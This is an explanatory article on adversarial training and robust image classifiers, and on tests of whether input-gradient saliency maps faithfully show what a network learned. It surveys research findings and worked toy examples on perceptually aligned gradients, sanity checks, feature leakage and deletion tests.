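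Adversarial training now usually means a stronger version of this, in which the weights minimise the worst loss within a distance e of each picture:

average over pictures of [ max L_c(x + d), over all changes d with |d| ≤ e ]

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent, which moves the image several steps along the loss gradient. Whenever a step takes the image further than e from the original, the method moves it back to the nearest permitted point.

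In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues compared the loss gradients of ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, such as dogs and birds. They only clipped extreme values and rescaled the gradients before displaying them. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed the edges of the object.

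They then followed the gradient much further than the limits used in training. For the simplified ImageNet, one network was trained with a Euclidean limit of 1, and the images could then be changed by a distance of up to 40. Spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values, a distance of 1 changes each value by less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255, and a distance of 40 by about 26 steps. Images altered using the ordinary network's gradient looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those altered using the robust network's gradient often looked like members of another class.

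On CIFAR-10, training a network to resist changes of up to 4/255 per pixel lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 92.20% to 86.54%. Under attack with the same limit, the robust network classified 57.79% of the pictures correctly, compared with 0.08% for the ordinary network.

A small mathematical model in the same paper helps explain the lower accuracy and the noisy gradients. Each example has one strong feature that agrees with the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are almost pure noise. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.04 for one class and -0.04 for the other. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the correct class more than 99.99% of the time. A classifier that uses only this average has a gradient that is spread thinly over the 10,000 weak features and is zero for the strong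 one.

An attacker can defeat this classifier by shifting every weak feature by 0.08, which is small compared with the noise but enough to make the average point to the wrong class. Tsipras and colleagues prove that adversarial training of a linear classifier in this setting puts all the weight on the strong feature. Accuracy drops to 95%, but the attack no longer works, and the gradient's only nonzero entry is at the feature a person would probably notice. They also prove that no classifier can avoid the trade-off in this setting. One that is right 99% of the time on unaltered examples can be right at most 19% of the time under attack. The proof shows how such a trade-off can arise, but real images needn't have this structure, so not every dataset necessarily has one.

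### Pictures made by a robust classifier

In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues used the same effect to generate pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a Euclidean limit of 3. For each new picture, they drew a starting image from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as the chosen class's training pictures, then took 60 steps to lower that class's cross-entropy loss while staying within a distance of 40 of the starting image.

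Simonyan and colleagues had avoided using the class probability to generate images, but the loss gradient worked well enough with a robust network. Random samples showed recognisable animals and objects, although the network classified only 45% of ordinary pictures correctly.

| Source of pictures | Inception Score (higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 259.0 | 36.0 |
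| BigGAN, a leading generator at the time | 233.1 | 7.4 |
| Real training pictures | 331.9 | |

The two measures rank the generators in opposite order. The Inception Score is higher when a separate trained network classifies the pictures confidently. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are in effect adversarial examples, which often fool other networks too, so their high score may come partly from fooling that network. BigGAN was far ahead on FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures.

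The starting images also explain part of the result, since they already have the typical colours and rough layout of the class. They can't fully explain it, because the researchers also turned photographs of one class into images of another, and rough hand-drawn sketches into realistic animals, without using starting images of this kind.

### Why robust gradients look like images

In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) found that this effect occurs not only with adversarial training but also with randomised smoothing, which makes a classifier robust by combining its predictions over many noisy copies of a picture. This suggests that robustness itself causes the effect, however the classifier was trained.

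Realistic images are a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, and researchers often picture them as a thin surface, or manifold, within it. A small change can move a photograph along the surface to another realistic image, or off the surface. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) proposes that a classifier's gradient looks sensible when the classifier is insensitive to changes off the surface, a property the paper calls off-manifold robustness, but still responds to changes along it.

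Two pixels are enough to see how this could work. Suppose the two pixels are equal in every realistic image, and compare two ways of computing a class's score:

| Score | Gradient | Effect of the change (0.01, -0.01) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x_1 + x_2 | (1, 1) | 0 |
| x_1 + x_2 + 10(x_1 - x_2) | (11, -9) | 0.2 |

The two scores are the same on every realistic image, so ordinary training doesn't favor the first. But the second has a gradient that points mostly off the surface, which an attacker can exploit. Adversarial training pushes the network to remove the extra term, leaving a gradient that runs along the surface.

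The argument also implies that a network can be too robust. If it has to be insensitive to large changes in every direction, it must become less sensitive to the differences between classes. The paper therefore predicts that gradients look best at an intermediate level of robustness.

To test this, the researchers compared input gradients with an estimate of the gradient of the log-density of real images. This second gradient gives the direction that makes an image more typical. For each of three kinds of robust training on CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness, peaked and then fell. On small ImageNet images, excessively robust networks lost both similarity and accuracy. The fall after the peak is the most persuasive evidence, because the simpler idea that more robustness always gives better gradients doesn't predict it.

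Newer evidence from privacy research also fits this account. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) reported that attackers who use a network's gradients to reconstruct the faces in its training data generally succeed more often against more robust networks.

However, a gradient that stays on the surface of realistic images need not point to a change that means anything to a person. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, 2026) and Salvatore and colleagues both cite work that found adversarial examples on this surface, so a network can be fragile along it too.

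The 2023 paper also has a weakness in its measurements, because it compared gradients using LPIPS, a measure of visual similarity that itself relies on a trained network. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) had already warned that claims about robust networks matching human vision rested mostly on researchers looking at pictures, and called for more rigorous tests. LPIPS improves on that approach, but it doesn't replace an experiment with people.

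### How many images a network accepts

The Samoyed that looked like noise was one example of an image that a network confidently misclassifies. In March 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure how many such images there are. For each class, they considered the set of all images that a network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they started from random noise, repeatedly moved the image along the gradient of log p_c (the negative of the loss gradient), kept the pixel values between 0 and 1, and stopped once the probability passed the threshold.

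They then estimated the number of dimensions in which the samples vary. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ_1, λ_2, ... of the samples along perpendicular directions:

dimension = (λ_1 + λ_2 + ...)² / (λ_1² + λ_2² + ...)

Three equal variances give 9/3 = 3. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give 36/18 = 2, because one direction dominates.

| Network | Values per picture | Dimension of accepted images | Dimension of real pictures of a class |
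| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |

(For ImageNet the threshold was 0.8.) The result was similar for CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. The set of images it matched closely with "a photo of a bedroom" had a dimension above 135,000, and so did the set it matched closely with a string of random letters.

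Salvatore and colleagues propose that adversarial examples arise because the images a network accepts as cats nearly fill the space of all images, which would put any photograph of a dog close to one of them. The squared difference between two independent random pixel values averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10-sized images, with 3,072 values each, have a squared distance of about 512. If the accepted images formed a flat set with d dimensions, only the remaining 3,072 - d directions would contribute to a random image's distance from it, and the squared distance would average (3,072 - d)/6. That is about 510 for d = 10 and only 2 for d = 3,060. The accepted images don't form an unlimited flat set, and the more realistic model Salvatore and colleagues use gives a squared distance of about 50 for d = 3,060.

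Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust ones had accepted sets that were lower in dimension and further from random images. But part of this pattern comes from the sampling method. Every sample begins as noise, and the search stops once the network's confidence is high enough. If a tiny change is enough for an ordinary network, the samples are still almost the original noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions. A high measured dimension may then mostly reflect how short the search was, and dimension and distance would be expected to go together.

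From practically any random starting point, a small change to the image makes an ordinary network confident of the chosen class. The changes needed were slightly smaller when starting from real photographs. The experiment is therefore good evidence that accepted images lie close to practically any image, but the exact dimensions are less certain.

Even robust classifiers produced recognisable samples from noise in only a few cases. For a network that withstood attack on 43% of test pictures, the samples for every class still looked like noise. For one that withstood attack on 71%, horses, dogs and deer were recognisable, but most other classes were not. The recognisable classes had the lowest dimensions, between 80 and 140. Santurkar and colleagues got better pictures, but they started from images that already resembled the class, which is an easier test than starting from noise.

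### Robust gradients inside other systems

Image generators are now much better at the job that Santurkar and colleagues gave to a classifier, and robust classifiers have become components of such systems. A diffusion model turns noise into a picture by removing a little noise at a time, and at each step a classifier's gradient can nudge the picture towards a chosen class. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022), an early example, used a robust classifier because an ordinary one's gradient tends to produce changes that a person can't see.

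*Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (Bojan, Sellam and colleagues, 2026) uses a robust classifier to correct a generator's mistakes. The generator also turns noise into pictures in small steps, but it can run in reverse. Running it backwards from real photographs gives intermediate images that lead back to real photographs. The researchers train the classifier to distinguish these from the intermediate images of an ordinary forward run. They then move each new image along the gradient of the log-probability of the class obtained from real photographs. On CIFAR-10, one correction lowered the FID from 4.34 to 3.57, and five corrections lowered it to 3.47.

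Without adversarial training, the gradients became unstable and extra corrections did not reliably help. This supports the case for robust gradients without relying on anyone to judge pictures by eye. Still, a network trained to estimate the gradient of the log-density directly did slightly better than the robust classifier, with an FID of 3.45 after one correction, and each of its corrections took half as many network evaluations.

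Zaher and colleagues use a robust network for explanation. They look for a counterfactual image, a realistic variation of a photograph that changes a classifier's prediction, such as a cat altered just enough to count as a dog. The usual method minimises

distance(original, new image) + λ × L_c(new image)

where c is the desired class. An adversarial attack can use the same formula, so the distance decides which of the two comes out. If it measures changes to pixels, invisible speckle is cheap and the result is an attack. Zaher and colleagues instead measure how much the inner layers of a robust ResNet-50 change, which makes speckle a poor way to change the prediction. They also let a generator draw every image, and they search for a whole path of images that starts at the photograph and ends in the new class.

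They tested this on ordinary classifiers. For pictures of cats, dogs and wild animals, their images had an FID of 8.3, compared with 12.7 for the best of four earlier methods. The gap was much larger on a version of FID that uses a robust network, at 9.1 against 28.3. All five methods changed the prediction in more than 90% of cases, so the new method's advantage is in how natural its images look.

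It is less clear how well these pictures explain an ordinary classifier. The generator and the robust network exclude the invisible patterns to which such a classifier is most sensitive. The new image does change the classifier's prediction, but it shows only one visible way to change it. An attack on the same photograph would show that much smaller changes also work.

### What an altered picture adds to a heatmap

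A heatmap can show where a network is sensitive, but usually not what it would respond to there. For example, Santurkar and colleagues trained a robust classifier only on horses and zebras, with a limit on the change to each pixel. Following its gradient from a zebra towards "horse" did not produce a plausible horse. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky. A heatmap of the zebra photograph might have marked the background, but it would not have shown that a bluer background counts in favour of "horse".

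Altering the image also shows how much the pixels must change before the prediction does. A heatmap doesn't show this because software rescales it for display, so it can look the same whether the prediction changes after one step per pixel or stays the same after 40. Running the network on the altered image gives the new prediction directly, without relying on the gradient's estimate.

For ordinary classifiers, even the unrecognisable pictures are informative. AlexNet gave a 99.7% probability of "Samoyed" to a picture in which no person could find one, so a visible dog shape is not necessary for a confident answer. A heatmap that is brightest on a real dog may suggest that the network recognises the dog by its shape. Even a perfectly accurate heatmap could still give no hint that the shape is unnecessary, because it describes the network's behaviour only for images very close to that photograph.

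## Tests of whether input gradients show what the network learned

Automatic differentiation computes the input gradient exactly, and a finite-difference check can confirm it. Neither shows that pixels with larger derivatives matter more to the network's prediction than pixels with smaller ones. *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (Shah, Jain and Netrapalli, 2021) spells out this further assumption. The assumption could be false of a trained network even if every derivative is correct. Location scores can't test it, because using them already assumes that the network relies on the object.

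### Randomising the weights and the labels

If a map shows what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this idea into two tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018).

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" describes two tests. The first replaces trained weights with random ones, starting at the logits and working down towards the pixels. For Inception-v3 this took 17 steps, and the map for the same photograph was redrawn after each one. A variant of this test randomises one layer at a time and leaves the rest intact. The second test shuffles the labels of the training pictures and trains a new network until it gets more than 95% of them right. Such a network has memorised its training pictures, and on new ones it does no better than guessing.

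They compared the maps before and after using the rank correlation between pixels, computed both with the signs and with absolute values. They also used SSIM, which measures structural similarity between patches of two images, and the correlation between summaries of the edge directions in the two maps.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests, but guided backpropagation did not. Guided backpropagation keeps a derivative at a ReLU only if the hidden unit was active and the derivative is positive, which gives much cleaner pictures. Its maps stayed almost the same even when every weight in the network was random.

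The four-pixel classifier illustrates how this can happen. For class 3, the derivatives with respect to the hidden values are 0.5, -2 and 1. Ordinary backpropagation drops the last one, because unit 3 is inactive, and gives (2.5, -1, -2, -0.5). Guided backpropagation also drops the -2 and gives (0.5, 1, 0, -0.5). For class 1 it gives (1, 2, 0, -1), exactly twice the result for class 3. After rescaling for display, the maps for the two classes are identical, although the true gradients are very different.

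With gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 were given random weights. The correlation of absolute values stayed well above zero, but the correlation with signs included fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) attribute these results to multiplying by the pixel values, which do not depend on the weights.

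Even a plain gradient can contain edges that don't come from training. Adebayo and colleagues show this for a network that slides a single 3 by 3 filter over the image, applies ReLU and adds up the results. The derivative at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. In a uniform area, the pattern of active units is the same everywhere, so the derivative is too. At an edge the pattern changes, so the edge appears in the gradient whether the filter is trained or random.

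A method that fails the weight test cannot help reveal what the network learned in training, at least for the networks and images tested. Passing shows much less, because a program that used the weights only to seed a random number generator and then output noise would also pass.

### Objections to the randomisation test

The first objection was to the measurements. In *A Note about: Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied to a related paper by some of the same researchers. They argued that taking absolute values discards the signs, which are the part of the map that changes. Integrated gradients pass the test when the signs are kept.

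In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) object to the choice of pictures in tests that compare the maps of trained and random networks. The digit is the only thing in an MNIST picture, so even a random network's map may mark it. The two networks' maps are then similar because of the task, but the method looks insensitive to the weights.

They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should focus on a part of the image that a random one would not. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to identify what was added and another to identify the digit. In another, they put two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only one of the two determined the label. With both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation, the random networks' maps covered both photographs,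 while the trained network's map covered only the relevant one. Guided backpropagation did as well as the plain gradient on these tests.

These results show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the weights. They are less reassuring for ordinary photographs of one central object, because the original test found almost no change for such images. Yona and Greenfeld accept that a map should depend on the network, but doubt that this requirement is strict enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

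Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. SSIM contains the factor

(2 × cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where A and B are matching patches of the two maps and C is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, their covariance is zero on average and the factor is close to its minimum for maps that are not negatively related. Gradients of deep ReLU networks behave a lot like noise. A low similarity score for the plain gradient may therefore come from its sensitivity to the weights, from its speckle, or from both, and the score doesn't separate them.

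They also object that randomising from the top leaves much of the network unchanged. In the four-pixel classifier, with any random weights on the logits, every logit gradient is still a combination of (1, 2, 0, -1) and (-1, 1, 1, 0), the weights of the two active hidden units. If the output of the lower layers does not depend on a pixel, no choice of upper layers can make the network respond to it, so an accurate map has to leave that pixel dark both before and after randomisation.

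Strongly active units also tend to stay influential when weights are randomised. If one group of units is at least ten times as active as another group of the same size, and random weights give the stronger group a positive total, then by Binder and colleagues' theorem the weaker group matches that total at most about 3% of the time. Skip connections, which copy values past a layer, preserve even more. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were still clearly correlated. The network had hardly changed, so a nearly unchanged map still described it fairly.

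Binder and colleagues conclude that the test should determine only whether the map responds to the weights, and they advise against using the scores to rank methods that pass.

*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023) proposes two versions of the test meant to fix the scoring, and *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024) develops them further. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the effect of noise. The other drops the similarity measure and checks how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. A map that is already noise can't become much more complex, so it should no longer get a top score.

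### Pictures in which only one block matters

Randomisation can show that a map depends on the network, but not that it marks the right pixels, which can only be checked if the right pixels are known. Shah and colleagues built the BlockMNIST dataset for this purpose. Each picture has two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other, the null block, contains a square with lines through it that is the same for both classes. The digit is at the top in half of the pictures and at the bottom in the rest.

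The ordinary and robust versions of a ResNet-18 and a fully connected network all classified 99.99% of new pictures correctly. Blanking out the null block left almost every prediction unchanged, so the networks evidently used the digit.

The ordinary networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while the robust networks' gradients highlighted the digit but not the null block. The results were the same for other pairs of digits and for all ten digits.

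Shah and colleagues suspected that the gradient for one picture also marks places where other pictures have their digit, an effect they call feature leakage. To check this, they made a second dataset in which the digit is always at the top. Ordinary networks trained on it had gradients that marked only the digit. These networks had learned to ignore the bottom of the picture, so their accuracy fell to about 55%, close to guessing, when Shah and colleagues moved the digit there.

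They also considered whether the marks were left over from the networks' initial random weights. This is unlikely, because on four standard datasets the gradients after training were uncorrelated with those before training and at least ten times as large.

Leakage also affects methods other than the plain gradient. In ordinary networks, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and even covering patches of the image all highlighted the null block.

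The score is probably sensitive to the null block, since drawing part of a digit there would change it, and Shah and colleagues grant that the marks seem natural in hindsight. But someone who sees a bright null block will conclude that it contributed to the prediction, which is false in BlockMNIST.

### Why the gradient leaks

Shah and colleagues prove that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the problem. In the smallest case, each picture is a list of ten numbers. One of the first five, picked at random, is 1 for one class and -1 for the other. The other nine are 0, so the last five never carry any information. For the example (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0), an ideal map would mark only the third position.

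The proof concerns a network with one hidden layer of unlimited width. According to an earlier theorem by Chizat and Bach, if training such a network converges, it converges to a classifier with the largest possible margin. The margin is the smallest score that the classifier gives in favour of the right class, for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues work out one such classifier. If s stands for the sum x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5, its score is proportional to

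ReLU(1 + s) - ReLU(1 - s)

The loss depends on the first five numbers only through their sum, so its derivative is the same for all five, whichever one carries the signal. Its derivative with respect to each of the last five is zero. The gradient therefore shows which positions carry the signal in at least some examples, but not which one carries it in this example.

Adding up the numbers is an efficient solution because it uses the same hidden units for every example. If the network had a separate detector for each position, each detector would contribute to only one example in five.

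This solution is also fragile, which helps explain why robust networks behave differently. Suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.35. Lowering the first five by that amount takes the sum from 1 to -0.75 and flips the prediction. The informative number only falls to 0.65, and the others reach at most 0.35 in size, so separate detectors with a threshold of 0.5 would still identify it. The derivatives of those detectors are zero at every other position.

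Experiments with 10,000 hidden units agree with this. An ordinary network's gradient gave equal weight to all five positions, while the gradient of a network trained against changes of 0.35 marked only the informative one. The explanation for the adversarially trained network is still a conjecture, because Shah and colleagues could not derive the classifier that adversarial training leads to. The proof for ordinary networks covers longer blocks with a little noise, but not deep networks or photographs. It still shows that the assumption does not hold in general, since a network can classify perfectly while its gradient marks positions that contributed nothing to its prediction for that input.

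### Adding a constant to every picture

The next test changes the pixel values in a way that should make no difference. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, added a constant m to every input and adjusted the first layer to compensate. If a hidden unit computes w · x + b, its replacement uses the constant b - w · m:

w · (x + m) + (b - w · m) = w · x + b

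Every later value is then the same in both networks, so f_2(x + m) = f_1(x). Because m is fixed, a small change to x has the same effect in both networks, so their gradients are equal. If g is that gradient, gradient-times-input is g × x for the first network and g × (x + m) for the second, multiplied pixel by pixel, so the two results differ by g × m.

For the four-pixel classifier, setting m = -1 makes black -1 and white 0. The constants 2, 1 and 1 in the three hidden units compensate for the shift.

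| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original pixel value | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shifted pixel value | -0.5 | 0 | -1 | -0.5 |
| Gradient of z_2, both networks | -2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input, original | -1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradient-times-input, shifted | 1 | 0 | -2 | 0 |

Pixel 2 goes from the largest entry to zero, although the two networks treat every picture in the same way.

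Kindermans and colleagues ran the test with the same shift on a network that classifies MNIST digits. The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient-times-input did not. The result for integrated gradients depended on the baseline image. A baseline of zeros gave different maps for the two networks, while one filled with the darkest pixel value gave identical maps. SmoothGrad behaves like whichever method it averages.

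The constant can differ from pixel to pixel. For gradient-times-input, choosing m_i = s_i/g_i - x_i produces any desired map s for one picture, wherever the gradient g_i isn't zero. Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat to build such a shift for a digit. They also shifted the inputs by a checkered pattern, which then appeared in the map for integrated gradients with either baseline.

The baseline is again the cause, because in the table zero stands for black in one network and white in the other. Shifting the baseline together with the images would leave integrated gradients unchanged. The test therefore shows that one needs to know the baseline to interpret such a map.

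The plain gradient passes the test, but this rules out very little. Guided backpropagation also passes, even though it does poorly on the random-weights test. Other changes that don't affect any prediction can still alter a logit gradient, as in the earlier example of adding the same function to all the logits.

### Deleting and restoring pixels

The previous tests all require a special network or dataset, but the deletion and insertion tests need only one trained classifier and one photograph. The deletion test removes pixels in order, starting with those the map ranks highest, and records the network's confidence after each step. If the map is right, confidence should drop quickly, so a small area under the confidence curve is good. The insertion test starts from an empty picture and restores the pixels in the same order, so a large area is good. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026) still use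 these two curves as their main test of faithfulness in *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, and the plain gradient is among the methods they compare.

A network requires a value for every pixel, so "removing" a pixel means replacing its value with a chosen one. Pixel 3 of the four-pixel image is already black. Replacing it with black leaves the probability of class 2 at 0.245, but replacing it with white raises that probability to 0.620. Whether the pixel appears irrelevant or important therefore depends on the replacement color.

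In a full-size picture, the replacement also creates images unlike any in the training data. The network's confidence may then drop because of the strange black squares, almost regardless of their position.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much this affects the test's result in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*. They used a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They tested Grad-CAM, HiResCAM and attention-based methods rather than plain pixel gradients, but the problem lies in the test and would affect any map. They removed patches in four ways. Two used black and white values far outside the scans' normal range, and a third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, makes the transformer skip the patch, so it needs no replacement value.

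The table gives the area under the deletion curve, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout weights attention rollout by the gradient of the chosen class.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
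| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method scores about the same as a random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse. All the scores in that column are near one third, about what guessing among three classes would give, so the first few black patches probably wiped out the prediction wherever they were. With attention masking, every method in the table clearly beats the random order.

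The top-ranked method also changed. Rollout was marginally ahead with black patches, Grad-CAM was ahead with white patches and with the darkest value, and the two tied with attention masking. Grad-CAM led on insertion, 0.637 to 0.621, but rollout led on deletion over the first 30% of the steps. These gaps are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, so the study is better evidence that the test cannot distinguish the two methods than that their ranking changes.

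The choice of class mattered more. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three classes, to compare it fairly with methods that ignore the class, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475. The results come from 116 test scans and a classifier that was only 57% accurate, so the ranking may not carry over to other networks. Attention masking can't be used on convolutional networks such as ResNet-50.

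A softer replacement is to blur the patch, which removes texture but keeps the colours. Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches in each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient-times-input and integrated gradients, the reverse of its result with random weights. Both results can be correct, because a map that traces edges may be good at finding places where blurring hurts a classifier, even if it reveals little about what this particular classifier has learned.

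Removal tests can rule out a ranking that does no better than a random order, provided replacing the removed regions leaves the network working normally. They score a single ranking of the regions, but some regions matter only in combination. Gu and colleagues therefore search directly for a good set of regions by masking many combinations and running the network on each. Their method does very well on the insertion and deletion tests, but this is weak evidence that the sets are good explanations, because the search optimises nearly the same quantity that the tests measure.

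### Retraining on the pixels that remain

Another way to deal with unnatural images is to train a new network on them, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. Shah and colleagues rank the pixels of every training and test picture by the original network's gradient. They then train one new network on pictures that keep only the top k% of pixels, and another on pictures that keep only the bottom k%. Their score, DiffROAR, is the difference in accuracy:

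DiffROAR = accuracy with the top k% - accuracy with the bottom k%

A random ranking scores zero on average. If large derivatives mark the informative pixels, the score should be positive.

For ordinary ResNets on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the score was negative whenever k was below about 40%, meaning that the pixels with the *smallest* derivatives were more useful for recognising the class. A fully connected network scored about zero on Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, and another scored above zero on photographs of house numbers. Robust networks had positive scores on all four datasets. With k at 20%, three other convolutional designs scored roughly -5, 2 and 1 percentage points after ordinary training, compared with about 15 after adversarial training.

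Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNets, differentiating the cross-entropy loss instead of the logit. The ordinary networks again scored below zero, this time for k below 30%, and the robust networks scored above zero. The failure is therefore not a side effect of differentiating the logit. Feature leakage could explain a score near zero, but it is less clear why it would produce a negative one.

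The score after retraining measures the new networks, so it applies to the original network only if all of them rely on the same features. Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies to support this assumption but cannot guarantee it. A new network might also learn the class from the pattern of blank pixels, because the gradient for the predicted class determines which pixels are blanked. Without retraining, the results were less consistent, as ordinary ResNets still failed but ordinary fully connected networks passed.

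The method is also uninformative when pixels duplicate each other. If every pixel is positive in one class and negative in the other, a network can recognise the class from any few of them. DiffROAR is then zero for every ranking, including one that correctly identifies the pixels the original network uses.
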